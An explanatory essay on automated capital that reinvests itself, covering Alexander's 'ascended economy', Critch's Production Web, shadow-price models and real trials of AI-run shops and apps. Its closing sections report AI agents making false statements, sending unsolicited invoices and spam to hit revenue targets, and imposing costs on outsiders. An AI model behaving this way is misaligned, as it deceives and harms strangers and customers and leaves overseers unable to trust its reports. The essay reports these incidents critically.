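# Automated capital that reinvests itself: how profit-seeking systems without human decision-makers could change whom the economy serves

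## What self-reinvesting capital is and where the idea came from

Self-reinvesting capital means productive assets, chiefly computing systems, run by software that spends and reinvests their earnings without human decisions. The software sells what the assets produce, pays the bills and uses whatever remains to buy more assets. No large business works this way today. The idea comes from speculation about advanced automation, and it differs from the more familiar worry that machines will take people's jobs. Businesses now make bread, films and bus rides because people will pay for them, and people can pay because they earn wages or own property. If machines earned, owned and spent on a large scale, production might shift toward what the machines buy, and an economy could grow fast while most people got little of what it made.

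### A computing business that keeps its profits

A hypothetical company owns one data centre, worth $100 million including its computers. Over a year, customers pay $60 million to use AI models that run there. The company spends $20 million on electricity, cooling and repairs, and another $25 million replacing ageing chips just to maintain its capacity. It has $15 million left.

The building and the chips are the company's capital. Economists have never agreed on one meaning for that word, as Carissimo and Korecki (2024) found when they compared the main schools in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*. Classical economists counted both lasting equipment and the materials that production uses up. The usual textbook definition is narrower, covering only durable, produced goods that can be used in further production, but it still includes chips and buildings.

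The company can send the $15 million to its shareholders, who may spend it on holidays or a new roof. Money that leaves the business and reaches a person who can spend it is a payout. Or the company can order more chips, which is investment, meaning output that goes into new productive assets and so isn't there for anyone to consume. The factory that made those chips, for example, could have made parts for games consoles. If the company invests its whole surplus and goes on earning 15 percent a year, its $100 million becomes about $201 million in five years. If it pays out half, it has about $144 million. This cycle of earning, paying costs, buying more assets and earning again is the reinvestment loop. These totals depend mostly on the assumed 15 percent return, and a fall of a quarter in the price of computing would leave no surplus.

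It also matters why customers buy. When a student pays for an hour with an AI tutor, that is final demand, a purchase for the buyer's own use. A chip designer who pays for an hour on the same computers to test a circuit is buying an intermediate good, one used to make another good. The computers do much the same thing in both cases, and only the buyer's purpose differs. Long chains of intermediate purchases are normal. A mill buys wheat, a bakery buys flour, a café buys bread, and a customer buys a sandwich to eat. With self-reinvesting capital, the chain might never reach a final consumer.

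Official statistics could easily fail to show the change. Gross domestic product, the standard measure of an economy's output, counts investment as final demand alongside consumption. An economy that put nearly all its output into chips, mines and power stations could therefore show strong growth while households bought less each year.

People already run a version of this loop on a large scale. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, with forecasts of about twice that for 2026. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. At least one leading AI developer, Anthropic, was far from financing itself in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's own projections, that Anthropic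 took in $4.5 billion that year and spent $9.7 billion, about $6.8 billion of it on computing. Outside investors cover a gap like that because they hope for an eventual payout.

### Work, management and ownership

Software could take over a company's work, its management, or its ownership and investment. People who discuss "autonomous companies" often treat these as a single change, but any one can happen without the others.

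Automated work is the most familiar part of self-reinvesting capital. 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees* describes a founder, Andrew Pignanelli, who uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to do many of the jobs at his company. On some days he spends more on AI computing than on salaries, and on the day of one talk the computing bill was $4,000. But Pignanelli can still change the company's purpose.

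Under automated management, software sets the prices, picks the suppliers and decides what to stock. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* describes an example, the vending-machine trials by the firm Andon Labs. The vending machine's owner can still take the money it brings in or shut it down.

Automated ownership and investment would remove that person as well. Software would control the surplus and decide whether to buy more chips, acquire a rival company or pay a dividend, and no shareholder could overrule it. Ordinary finance has no exact equivalent. An index fund comes close because it buys shares by formula, but its savers can sell their holdings on any working day and spend the money.

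Wages and profits both stop reaching people as a matter of course only when software has taken over the work, the management and the investment. A family might own a factory staffed by robots and managed by an algorithm, but if they spend all the profit on racehorses, the economy still produces what they want. Software might instead control a fund that owns a chain of restaurants with human cooks and waiters. Nobody decides where the profits go, but much of the revenue still reaches people as wages, which they spend as they please. Even with all three automated, the software might follow a rule that sends half of each year's surplus to pensioners. Whether people received anything would depend on a rule of that sort, and no person would be involved who could reconsider it.

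*The Autofac Era*, an informal forecast, describes an economy where machines do much of the work but people still drive all economic activity as consumers, so it doesn't go this far.

### The battery company

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote the best-known version of the full scenario. He sketched it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Book Review* (2016), which discusses Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*. In that book, Hanson, an economist, imagines an economy of "ems", human minds copied into computers. Readers objected, and two days later Alexander reworked the sketch in *Ascended Economy?*, which gave the scenario its usual name.

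His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor of the battery believes that technology can improve the human race. The workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. Eventually, a mother buys a car so she can drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the people in every position there want other things.

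The company then replaces the inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies a design and keeps the versions that do best. Robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent business-running algorithm replaces the chief executive. Alexander points out that each of these decisions is good for profit, so an ordinary board looking after ordinary shareholders could make all of them. At this stage the company is still somewhat connected to human wants through its shareholders and the mother with the car.

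Alexander next replaces the shareholders with a venture capital fund run by an algorithm. (In the *Book Review* version, banks that lend only to increase their own value replace them.) He also removes the mother, and the batteries now power trucks that carry raw materials. Finally, he supposes that the same has happened everywhere. Automated banks lend to automated companies, which sell to one another. The companies dig mines, lay railways and build robot factories, and they sell the robots to companies that need more. He calls the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless."

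The last replacement in the story is harder to explain than the others. A company gains by swapping a worker for a cheaper robot or finding a better chief executive, but not by getting rid of a paying customer. The mother can disappear from the battery market only if she runs out of money or the trucking firms outbid her, and the battery company's pursuit of profit explains neither. In the *Book Review*, Alexander had written that efficiency favours eliminating people at every step, as consumers as well as workers and investors. That holds for workers and may hold for investors, but it needs a separate argument for consumers.

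Alexander had a better account of how investment might pass out of human control. His model was The DAO, a leaderless fund that allocated money according to its members' votes and ran on Ethereum, a system for executing financial agreements as computer code. He imagined a programmer combining such a fund with a successful machine-learning investor. People would send it money and get back more a couple of years later, and it would have an advantage over hedge funds because no human manager would take fees. But such a fund still makes payouts, while the battery story requires one that keeps the money permanently, and it is hard to see why a saver would choose that. The closest example in the post is a philanthropist who endows an automated charity for mathematical research. Alexander thought that such bodies would influence the economy only in proportion to the money they held.

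He raised other doubts himself. He reasoned that people would probably remain the ultimate shareholders, and that companies would probably still trace back to something a person wanted, unless two of them, such as a steel producer and a maker of mining robots, accidentally ended up trading only with each other. He also thought companies could drift away from human needs more slowly. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and any human buyer, and each layer served the next slightly wrong, the errors could add up to a large one by the hundredth. As an example of something already hard to connect with anyone's needs, he cited a proposal for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit the time signals take to cross the ocean.

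"I don't think the future will be like this," Alexander wrote. He expected superintelligent AI to arrive suddenly, in a laboratory, before anyone could build an economy around it. He thought the ascended economy would result if most of Hanson's assumptions held (AI is hard to build, no sudden leap in intelligence comes soon, and growth is fast) but ems were not the workforce.

### Before and after Alexander

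Alexander described his post as "inspired by" the philosopher Nick Land because he thought he might be misreading him. Epoch Magazine finds the theme in Land's 1994 essay "Meltdown", where capitalism seems to run as an autonomous and inhuman circuit. Land's later essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* puts the idea more plainly. It starts from the thermostat, which holds a room at one temperature by correcting every drift. Land thinks capitalism does the opposite, because commerce and industry stimulate each other and nothing brings the process back to where it began. "It grows in order to grow," he writes, and mankind is only its "temporary host". Land does not regard this as a misfortune. His claim is hard to test, because he holds that anything able to keep feeding the acceleration is capital by nature. The battery company is easier to examine, since one can at least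 ask who would make each replacement, and why.

The idea is older than both writers. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx described how a capitalist spends money on materials and labour, then sells the product for more than it cost. The enlarged sum is "afresh converted into capital, and so over and over again", though this process still needed workers. In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", automatic factories keep consuming raw materials and delivering goods after a war, whatever the survivors want.

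The most developed later version is the "Production Web" of the AI researcher Andrew Critch, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch tells the story several times, varying whether software takes over management or engineering first, and whether companies abandon banks for digital currencies or banks automate to keep up with their customers. In every version, companies that automate less fall behind, and the automated ones in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly among themselves. Critch concludes that competitive pressure drives the process, whichever firm or program takes a given step. Critch assumes this pressure without measuring it, so the stories illustrate the claim more than they support it. They do show that people could lose control while keeping their titles. The companies still have human board members,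 who can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

Hanson disputed a different part of the argument, Alexander's view that minds devoted wholly to work would have little value. Alexander had seen almost no interesting difference between an ascended economy and a world of ems drugged into single-minded devotion to their jobs. Hanson answered the book review in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that people admire workaholics, and that rest, wandering thoughts and love help workers produce, so competition would not simply eliminate these parts of life. This is a fair defence of minds that began as human ones, but a much weaker defence of an algorithm that designs batteries. An em who pays to hear a concert because she likes music is a consumer, and her ticket is final demand in any useful sense. Whether an economy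 without people has lost its final demand therefore depends partly on whether anything in it wants things for their own sake.

### What the scenario leaves open

An automated business has to cover its electricity and replacement chips before it can grow. Its revenue might pay for both these costs and its growth, or it might need investors who expect their money back. Someone also has to hold legal title to the chips. If that is a person, or a fund with people behind it, it is unclear who could demand a payout and whether they would.

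Binder (2026) argues from US industry data, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At or near that pace, small differences in how much each owner reinvests would soon become large differences in wealth. Capital that never pays out might outgrow everything else, or its returns might fall as it accumulated.

In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, cousin_it (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, calls it a fallacy to suppose that people must buy the economy's output, since AI companies could trade with one another in order to grow. The post says such an economy "can easily be imagined". That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the trade would be profitable, or what people would get from an economy that didn't need them as customers.

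## How profit directs production toward what buyers want

A company can pursue profit and still make what people want. A bakery makes money on a loaf only if someone pays more for it than the flour, the oven and the baker's time cost. If the bakery loses money on rye bread, its customers value the loaves less than other buyers value those inputs, and dropping the rye frees the inputs for something else.

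In *Human Action*, the economist Ludwig von Mises compared business owners to helmsmen and consumers to the captain. Only sellers of finished goods deal with consumers directly, but they pass consumers' demands on to their suppliers through what they buy, so demand for sandwiches eventually reaches the flour mill. A manufacturer who spends money that customers won't "refund" in the price loses it, and someone with better judgment takes over the business.

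Software that bought flour and sold bread at a profit would respond to the same prices, even if no human made its decisions. The pursuit of profit alone therefore can't explain how Alexander's battery company lost the mother as a customer.

### McAllester's automated economy

The computer scientist David McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, gives a mathematical version of the argument for an economy where no person works in manufacturing or management. His model has a list of commodities, numbered *i*, and a list of production processes, numbered *k*. A process is like a recipe. It turns some commodities into others in fixed proportions, and it can run at any rate *z*ₖ from zero upward. Nature also supplies an endowment of some commodities, such as land. The amount of commodity *i* left over once every process has taken its inputs is

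*x*ᵢ = Endowᵢ + Σₖ *z*ₖ (Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ)

Outₖᵢ is the amount of commodity *i* that process *k* makes when it runs at a rate of one, and Inₖᵢ is the amount it uses. No *x*ᵢ can be negative, because the processes can't use more of anything than there is.

If *x*ᵢ is zero, production uses up the whole supply and consumers cannot buy any. McAllester calls this an internal commodity and gives the example of a car engine that is never sold separately. Everything else goes to market, where it has a price *p*ᵢ at which people buy exactly the amount available. McAllester takes the economy's purpose to be maximising consumption weighted by market price, Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. He compares this to a democracy in which people vote for products by buying them.

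Internal goods, such as engines, have no market price in this scheme because no consumer buys them, and McAllester sets their *p*ᵢ to zero. But a planner who treated them as free would waste them, so the planner needs another way to value them.

### Kantorovich's shadow prices

According to Gardner (1990), *L. V. Kantorovich*, engineers from the Plywood Trust brought the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich a problem in 1937 about eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood. They wanted as much peeled wood as possible, in fixed proportions, and the problem did not involve money.

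Gardner explains the solution with two machines and two kinds of wood. The first machine can peel 10 units of either kind. The second can peel 20 units of the first kind or 40 of the second, and the factory needs equal amounts of both. The best plan yields 20 of each. The first machine peels only the first kind, and the second splits its time equally between the two. To peel one more unit of the first kind, the second machine has to peel two fewer of the second, so the first kind is worth twice as much. If the factory used those values as prices, each machine's operator could maximise the value of the wood from that machine, and the best plan would be among the most valuable choices. The best plan doesn't always determine a single ratio of values. If the factory needed four units of the second kind for every one of the first, any ratio between one and two would work.

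These values are shadow prices. The shadow price of an input is its value worked out from what it adds to the final goods it helps to make. McAllester uses them to state what he calls Kantorovich's dualization theorem. A set of production rates is optimal, in the sense that no small feasible change would raise price-weighted consumption, if and only if there is a shadow price λᵢ ≥ 0 for each internal commodity such that

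Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ + λᵢ)(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ) = 0 for every process in use, and

Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ + λᵢ)(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ) ≤ 0 for every idle process.

Goods on sale to consumers have a market price and a λᵢ of zero, while internal goods have only a shadow price. The sum is then the profit of process *k* at a rate of one. At an optimum, every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. If an active process made a profit, running it a little faster would add more value than it used up, and if it made a loss, slowing it down would help.

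When a company breaks even, the money that consumers spend still ends up with the owners of resources such as electricity and land, because the company's costs include what it pays for them.

Economists give Kantorovich too much credit if, as McAllester writes, they generally say he showed that competing agents in a free market produce most efficiently. Gardner looked in Kantorovich's work for an explicit theorem about equilibrium in a whole economy and didn't find one. Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics with Kantorovich, adds in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975) that Kantorovich did little on using prices to decentralise decisions. The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that the right prices would support the best plan, not that companies trading with one another would find those prices.

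Kantorovich wanted the prices for use in a planned economy. In his prize lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), he described the task as giving local managers measures that "make profitable for them the decisions profitable for the system". Such measures are meant to align managers' decisions with the system's goal, but they don't determine what that goal should be.

### Chips and care

A small economy has 100 units of electricity and two processes. One uses one unit of electricity to make a chip. The other uses two units of electricity and one chip to provide a care service, such as an afternoon of robotic help for someone who can't cook or dress alone. People pay 5 for each service, no matter how many are available.

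A service takes three units of electricity, including the one used to make its chip. The economy can therefore provide about 33 services, and people spend about 167 on them. One more unit of electricity would provide another third of a service, so its shadow price is a third of the service's price of 5, or 1.67. A chip takes one unit of electricity to make, so its shadow price is also 1.67. The chip maker breaks even because it sells each chip for the 1.67 it spends on electricity. The care company also breaks even, since it pays 3.33 for electricity and 1.67 for a chip, then charges 5 for the service.

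Suppose someone proposes a heated swimming pool that uses four units of electricity per swim. At 1.67 a unit, a swim costs 6.67. If people will pay only 6, the pool loses money and should stay shut, because 25 swims would be worth 150 to them, while the care provided with the same electricity is worth 167. If they will pay 7, the swims would be worth 175, so the pool makes a profit and should open. The pool's owner can make the right choice without knowing that the care company exists.

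Then a self-reinvesting data centre enters the market, and its software offers 2.5 per chip for as many as it can get. (This example leaves aside where it gets the money.) Chip makers can now pay up to 2.5 for electricity, and they bid against one another until that is the price. A care service now costs 7.5 to provide, 5 for electricity and 2.5 for a chip. People still pay only 5, so the care company closes.

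| | People are the only final buyers | Software also offers 2.5 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of electricity | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Price of a chip | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Cost of a care service | 5 | 7.5 |
| Care services provided | about 33 | 0 |
| Chips that go to the software | 0 | 100 |
| Income of the electricity's owner | about 167 | 250 |

Every company is still following profit, and the new arrangement passes the same test as the old one, because the chip process breaks even and the idle care process would lose 2.5 on each service. But the chip is no longer an internal good, because it has a final buyer and a market price. Price-weighted consumption has risen from 167 to 250 if the software's purchases count, but has fallen to zero if only people's purchases count, as McAllester intends. The theorem holds for any set of final buyers, so passing its test is no evidence that the buyers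 are people. A chip maker also has no reason to check whether its buyers are people, since the software's money is worth the same to it.

Kantorovich once got into trouble because officials had come to treat scrap metal, an intermediate good, as an end in itself. A railway-car factory in Leningrad used his methods to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap. According to Gardner, this left the region's steel plants short of scrap, and the Communist Party summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy. The military intervened to protect him because it needed him for its atomic programme.

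Care disappears completely in the example only because everyone values it at exactly 5, so any offer above 1.67 per chip would close the care company and any offer below that would have no effect. Real buyers differ more in what they would pay. If ten people would each pay 9 for a service, they would still buy it at 7.5, and the software would get 70 chips instead of 100. To push people out, the software needs a lot of money as well as a high offer. With only 50 to spend, it could buy about 30 chips at roughly the old price, and people would still get about 23 services.

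The effect on people also depends heavily on who owns the electricity, because that owner's income has risen from 167 to 250. If the people who want care own it, they can still afford as many services as before (33 at 7.5 each), though they may prefer to spend some of the money on something else. If someone else owns it, the people who want care face the higher price without the extra income. If the software owns it, the 250 only moves between the software's own accounts, and no person receives it.

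### Unequal votes

Purchases were already unequal votes when only people made them, as McAllester acknowledges. Rich people have more purchasing power than poor people, though the needs of the poor are more pressing, and illness changes how much a purchase matters to someone. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if every consumer had the same basic income, then sets the issue aside.

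Estimates of how unequal the votes are in the United States differ by a factor of two. The official household survey attributes 22.9 percent of consumer spending in 2024 to the highest-income tenth of households. Moody's Analytics, a financial research firm, puts their share at 45.8 percent in 2025. Advisor Perspectives (2026) concludes that the survey figure is probably too low and the Moody's figure too high. Survey respondents forget some of their spending, and the rich are the least willing to answer. Moody's infers spending by estimating what each group saves and counting the rest of its income as spent. The economist Antoine Levy objects that the top tenth receive only 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and benefits and save more of it than others do, so their share of spending must be lower still. *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?* (Horwich, 2026) reports an experimental government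 series that fills in much of what the survey misses and puts the share at 25.7 percent for 2023. If Levy is right, the true figure is probably between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. Even by the survey figure, the average household in the top tenth has more than twice the vote of the average U.S. household.

When production follows profit, the poorest buyers sometimes have almost no influence over what gets made. Eflornithine is a drug for the late stage of sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal without treatment. US regulators approved it in 1990, but its manufacturer stopped making it in 1995, and the World Health Organization and Médecins Sans Frontières couldn't find another company to take over. That left doctors with melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that causes a severe brain reaction in 5 to 10 percent of patients and kills about half of those. In 2000,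 Bristol-Myers Squibb began selling eflornithine in wealthy countries as a cream for removing facial hair. *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis* (Eperon, Balasegaram and colleagues, 2014) calls this "the ultimate betrayal". Supplies for patients resumed after a campaign persuaded the original manufacturer's successor to donate the drug. No automated buyers were competing with the patients, who simply had less money than the people who wanted the cream.

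Mises knew that the rich cast more votes and defended the result. He argued that in a pure market people become rich by serving consumers well and stay rich only by continuing to do so, so their extra votes result from earlier voting. This is a weak defence of inherited fortunes, and Mises himself made an exception for monopoly. The argument also applies as much to self-reinvesting capital as to a rich person. The software in the example might have earned its first million by tutoring students who were delighted with it, and it would then have won its votes as fairly as anyone. But a millionaire buys a yacht because he wants it, while the software spends all its money on more chips, and people may never enjoy the result.

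Governments already have a way to correct for unequal votes when they judge their own projects. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to such decisions, starts from market prices but lets officials weight a gain according to who receives it:

welfare weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

A pound counts as about £2.46 for a group with half the national median income and about 41p for a group with twice the median, so it counts about six times as much for the poorer group. The formula's exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and another country could reasonably choose a different one. If no person is entitled to the software's earnings, there is no household income to put into the formula, so a government using these weights would have to decide separately whether to count the software's gains at all.

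*The Green Book* also lists cases where prices mislead even if everyone's money counts equally. A company with market power can charge far more than its costs. A power station that pollutes can sell electricity too cheaply because it doesn't pay for the harm to its neighbours. Buyers may not know that a product is bad for them. In each case, an automated company could follow prices perfectly and still make the wrong things.

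### Small changes and long-run growth

The theorem tests only small changes to an economy with fixed technology. McAllester notes that an arrangement can pass this test even when a larger change would lead to a much better one. Suppose someone invents a chip plant that needs 20 units of electricity to run, plus a fifth of a unit per chip. If the plant made all the chips, the economy could provide about 36 care services instead of 33. But below 25 chips, the plant uses more electricity than the old process, so an economy that changed only in small, profitable steps would never adopt it.

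The new plant's cost per chip falls as it grows, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Koopmans considered the failure to account for this the most conspicuous limitation of the linear models he and Kantorovich had developed, and pointed out that increasing returns also undermine competition. One large plant can undersell several small ones and then raise its prices.

In practice, McAllester expects the economy to move toward an optimum by gradient ascent, repeatedly measuring prices and adjusting production in whatever direction raises price-weighted consumption. He doesn't supply a procedure for doing this. He warns of possible "alignment vulnerabilities", ways for the process to drift from what people want as the economy changes, and leaves open whether it would drift.

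One such vulnerability is in the objective. Suppose people would pay 9 for each care service if only 20 were available. Software that maximised total revenue would cut the number of services from 33 to 20, raising revenue from 167 to 180, so people would pay more in total for less care. McAllester's condition avoids this because it evaluates each small change at fixed prices. An automated system that could influence the prices it measured might still cut services in this way.

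Kantorovich's models for Soviet planning described industrial production better than they described consumers' wants, which made it hard to choose the right objective for a plan. More computing power would help planners calculate the best plan, but it would not settle whose wants the plan should serve.

A growing economy must also keep dividing its output between consumption and investment. Koopmans described a standard model in which the best path maximises people's wellbeing over all future time. On that path, selling a machine today brings the same return as renting it out for a while and then selling it. But the two returns can also be equal at every moment on paths where the economy keeps adding capital while consumption dwindles toward nothing. An owner on such a path who compared only those returns would see nothing wrong. Ruling out these paths requires a further condition on where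 the capital stock ends up in the long run.

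## Whether an automated business can pay its own way

The earlier example left out where the data centre got the money to outbid the care company. An investor could supply it for a while, but software with no backer can spend only what it earns. Since 2025, several companies have given AI models real businesses to run, to test whether the models can earn enough to cover their costs. The models found suppliers, hired staff and made sales. But only the vending machine businesses came close to a steady profit, and people still stocked the shelves and approved the purchases.

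### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that acts online without continuing help from people. Such a system pays its own way if

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

All the amounts cover the same period, such as a month. Expected revenue is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. Inference is the cost of running the AI model, which suppliers usually charge for by the token, a fragment of text. Tools covers outside services such as paid search, and cloud covers rented computers and storage. Transactions are the fees for moving money, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts.

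Suppose an agent does the monthly accounts of small shops for $30 each. It has to redo one job in four, and it rents a server for $600 a month.

| | Each job | Busy month (100 jobs) | Quiet month (20 jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.00 | $3,000 | $600 |
| Inference | $10.00 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Tools | $2.00 | $200 | $40 |
| Transactions | $0.90 | $90 | $18 |
| Retries | $3.00 | $300 | $60 |
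| Cloud | | $600 | $600 |
| Surplus | | $810 | −$318 |

Each job leaves $14.10 toward the server, so the agent breaks even at 43 jobs a month. If busy and quiet months are equally likely, its expected surplus is $246 a month, which meets the condition. But if it starts with $300 and the first month is quiet, it can't pay its bills, so it also needs a larger reserve.

The condition leaves out rent, wages, stock and advertising, so it suits a business that works entirely online and finds its customers for free. If this agent had to spend $10 on advertising for every job, it would lose $190 even in a busy month.

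To grow, the agent has to earn more than it spends. A computer that could do the same work as the rented server might cost $8,100. The agent could save that much in ten busy months, or in about 33 months at its average surplus. If the computer lasts three years and uses $100 of electricity a month, it costs $325 a month to own, so the agent would need at least 24 extra jobs a month to cover it. Renting a second server would take only $600 up front, but the agent would then need 43 extra jobs a month to cover the rent. Unless the agent finds new customers, either choice only adds to its costs.

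Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can support themselves for long periods. They also note that tests of AI models rarely measure revenue and costs together, so a model can finish a job successfully and still lose money on it. Trials with real businesses provide some of the missing data.

### The trials

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the first of these trials with Andon Labs, the firm behind the vending machines mentioned earlier. Andon Labs later opened a shop and a café. Another firm, Bottleneck Labs, gave agents small online businesses to run.

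| Trial | Model | Money staked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one: an office shop, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A starting balance, left blank in the published instructions | Lost money over about a month |
| Project Vend, phase two: offices in three cities, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | The same business, continued | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | $60,000 left in September |
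| Andon Café, Stockholm, from spring 2026 | Gemini, then GPT 5.5 | 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) | 18,486 kronor left in June |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent for 24 hours, 2026 | GPT 5.6 Sol | $350 | No new revenue, $250.50 left |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents for 72 hours, 2026 | Seven models, including GPT 5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8, Grok 4.5 and Muse | $300 each | No revenue, $1,740.20 left of $2,100 |

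The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The model chose the stock, set prices and used the office chat system to deal with customers, who were all Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and posed as the wholesaler without the model's knowledge. The worst drop in the shop's value came when the model bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

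By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales at more than $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly helped them.

Results improved in the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes. The agent ran on newer models and had better tools, such as a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. It could also take payment before ordering. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. It is hard to tell how much the newer models contributed, because the tools and procedures changed too, and employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. The report gives no figure for the cost of running the models, so the shops could have made money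 on snacks and still failed the break-even condition.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a stronger claim from Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who said in June 2026 that he didn't think people could do much better than the machine in Anthropic's office. He may be right about a business this simple, but he gave no financial accounts, and his company has since begun offering its software for running businesses to others.

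The San Francisco shop was a much bigger test. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and the task of setting up a profitable shop. Luna designed the brand, hired the staff and stocked books, candles, prints and games. It forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted an SFGate reporter who found that revenue was far below the cost of the AI tokens alone, so the shop could not have broken even with free rent. It was also down $40,000, though some of that presumably paid for stock and fittings rather than running losses.

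The café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, sold more at first. It took in over $4,000 in its first fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported soon afterwards that sales had passed $5,700 but less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Mona was still running on Gemini then. Andon Labs later switched it to GPT 5.5, and by June the café had lost 93.8 percent of its money, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Most of the money was gone before the switch, so the final balance is weak evidence about GPT 5.5. The café also owed a $13,000 deposit early on. If that came out of the 300,000-kronor budget, it accounts for nearly half of the loss, and the café might get it back.

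Bottleneck Labs gave its first agent a working iPhone app called GutCheck, a computer, $350 and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. The firm reported a $447 loss in the title of *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50. The other $347.50 was probably inference, which the firm supplied without limit and the agent didn't pay for. Bottleneck Labs included inference in the loss for its second trial, adding about $2,800 of it to $360 of spending. This explanation isn't certain, because it implies a price of about $1.08 per million tokens read in the first trial and roughly $10 in the second. The firm may have counted tokens differently in the two trials.

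In the second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the firm told each agent to make as much money as it could and let it choose the business. One agent received $5, but the money came from the agent itself.

### Where the businesses failed

The office vending machines had customers from the start, because the employees worked beside them and could message the agent. The other businesses had to attract people. Bottleneck's seven agents sent 2,797 emails and bought ads that appeared 76 times, but they got only 11 genuine visitors and no users. The San Francisco shop had a good location, but the SFGate reporter was the only customer in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon and thought it sold nothing useful.

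Some of these failures had little to do with commercial judgement and came from obstacles that a person would have found easier to overcome. The agent running GutCheck couldn't post on Reddit or the product-listing site Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements through Apple and Meta. It got permission to promote the app on a forum for people with irritable bowel syndrome, but the forum's bot check blocked it. The forum's founder then agreed to post the message himself.

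Three days is also a short time in which to start a business, and many successful founders earned nothing in their first three. The Bottleneck trials are therefore better evidence of whether an agent can make quick sales than of what it could build in a year. The San Francisco shop had five months, so lack of time is a weaker explanation for its result. The café's early sales, by contrast, may overstate demand, since some customers came because an AI ran it, and that attraction would disappear if AI-run cafés became common.

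False statements were common in Andon Labs' vending trials. An agent running on GPT-5 described in detail a nonexistent program that filled Amazon shopping carts for a human to approve. Another, running on the smaller model gpt-oss-20b, told a customer that a four-person team set its prices, and gave their names when he asked. Andon Labs thinks most false statements are unintentional, for example when an agent no longer has the right information in its working memory, but it considers a few closer to deliberate deception.

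In the Bottleneck trials, agents used dishonest methods to raise the numbers they had been given as targets. The first agent spent its $99.50 on 50 testers and designed the campaign to give them a reason to buy the app. In the second trial, the agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's published code for problems. When email limits stopped its advertising, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. The agent running on Grok 4.5 sent another $81 of invoices. It also collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them so many offers to rewrite their résumés that one recipient complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

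If some of those strangers had paid, the money would have counted as revenue, because the break-even condition doesn't distinguish a satisfied customer from someone who paid a bill by mistake. An agent can also keep costs off its books by shifting them to others. The café's agent often sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistaken orders, and it sent the police an application for outdoor seating with a drawing of a street it had never seen. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) objects that these people hadn't agreed to take part and argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders.

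The agents controlled costs poorly, partly because they gave in to customers. In phase one of Project Vend, the agent offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed to stop, but it brought discounts back within days. During a "happy hour" at one of Andon Labs' machines, Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that filling its happy-hour orders would cost $493,345, compared with $40 of revenue, and it cancelled orders after asking Andon for advice.

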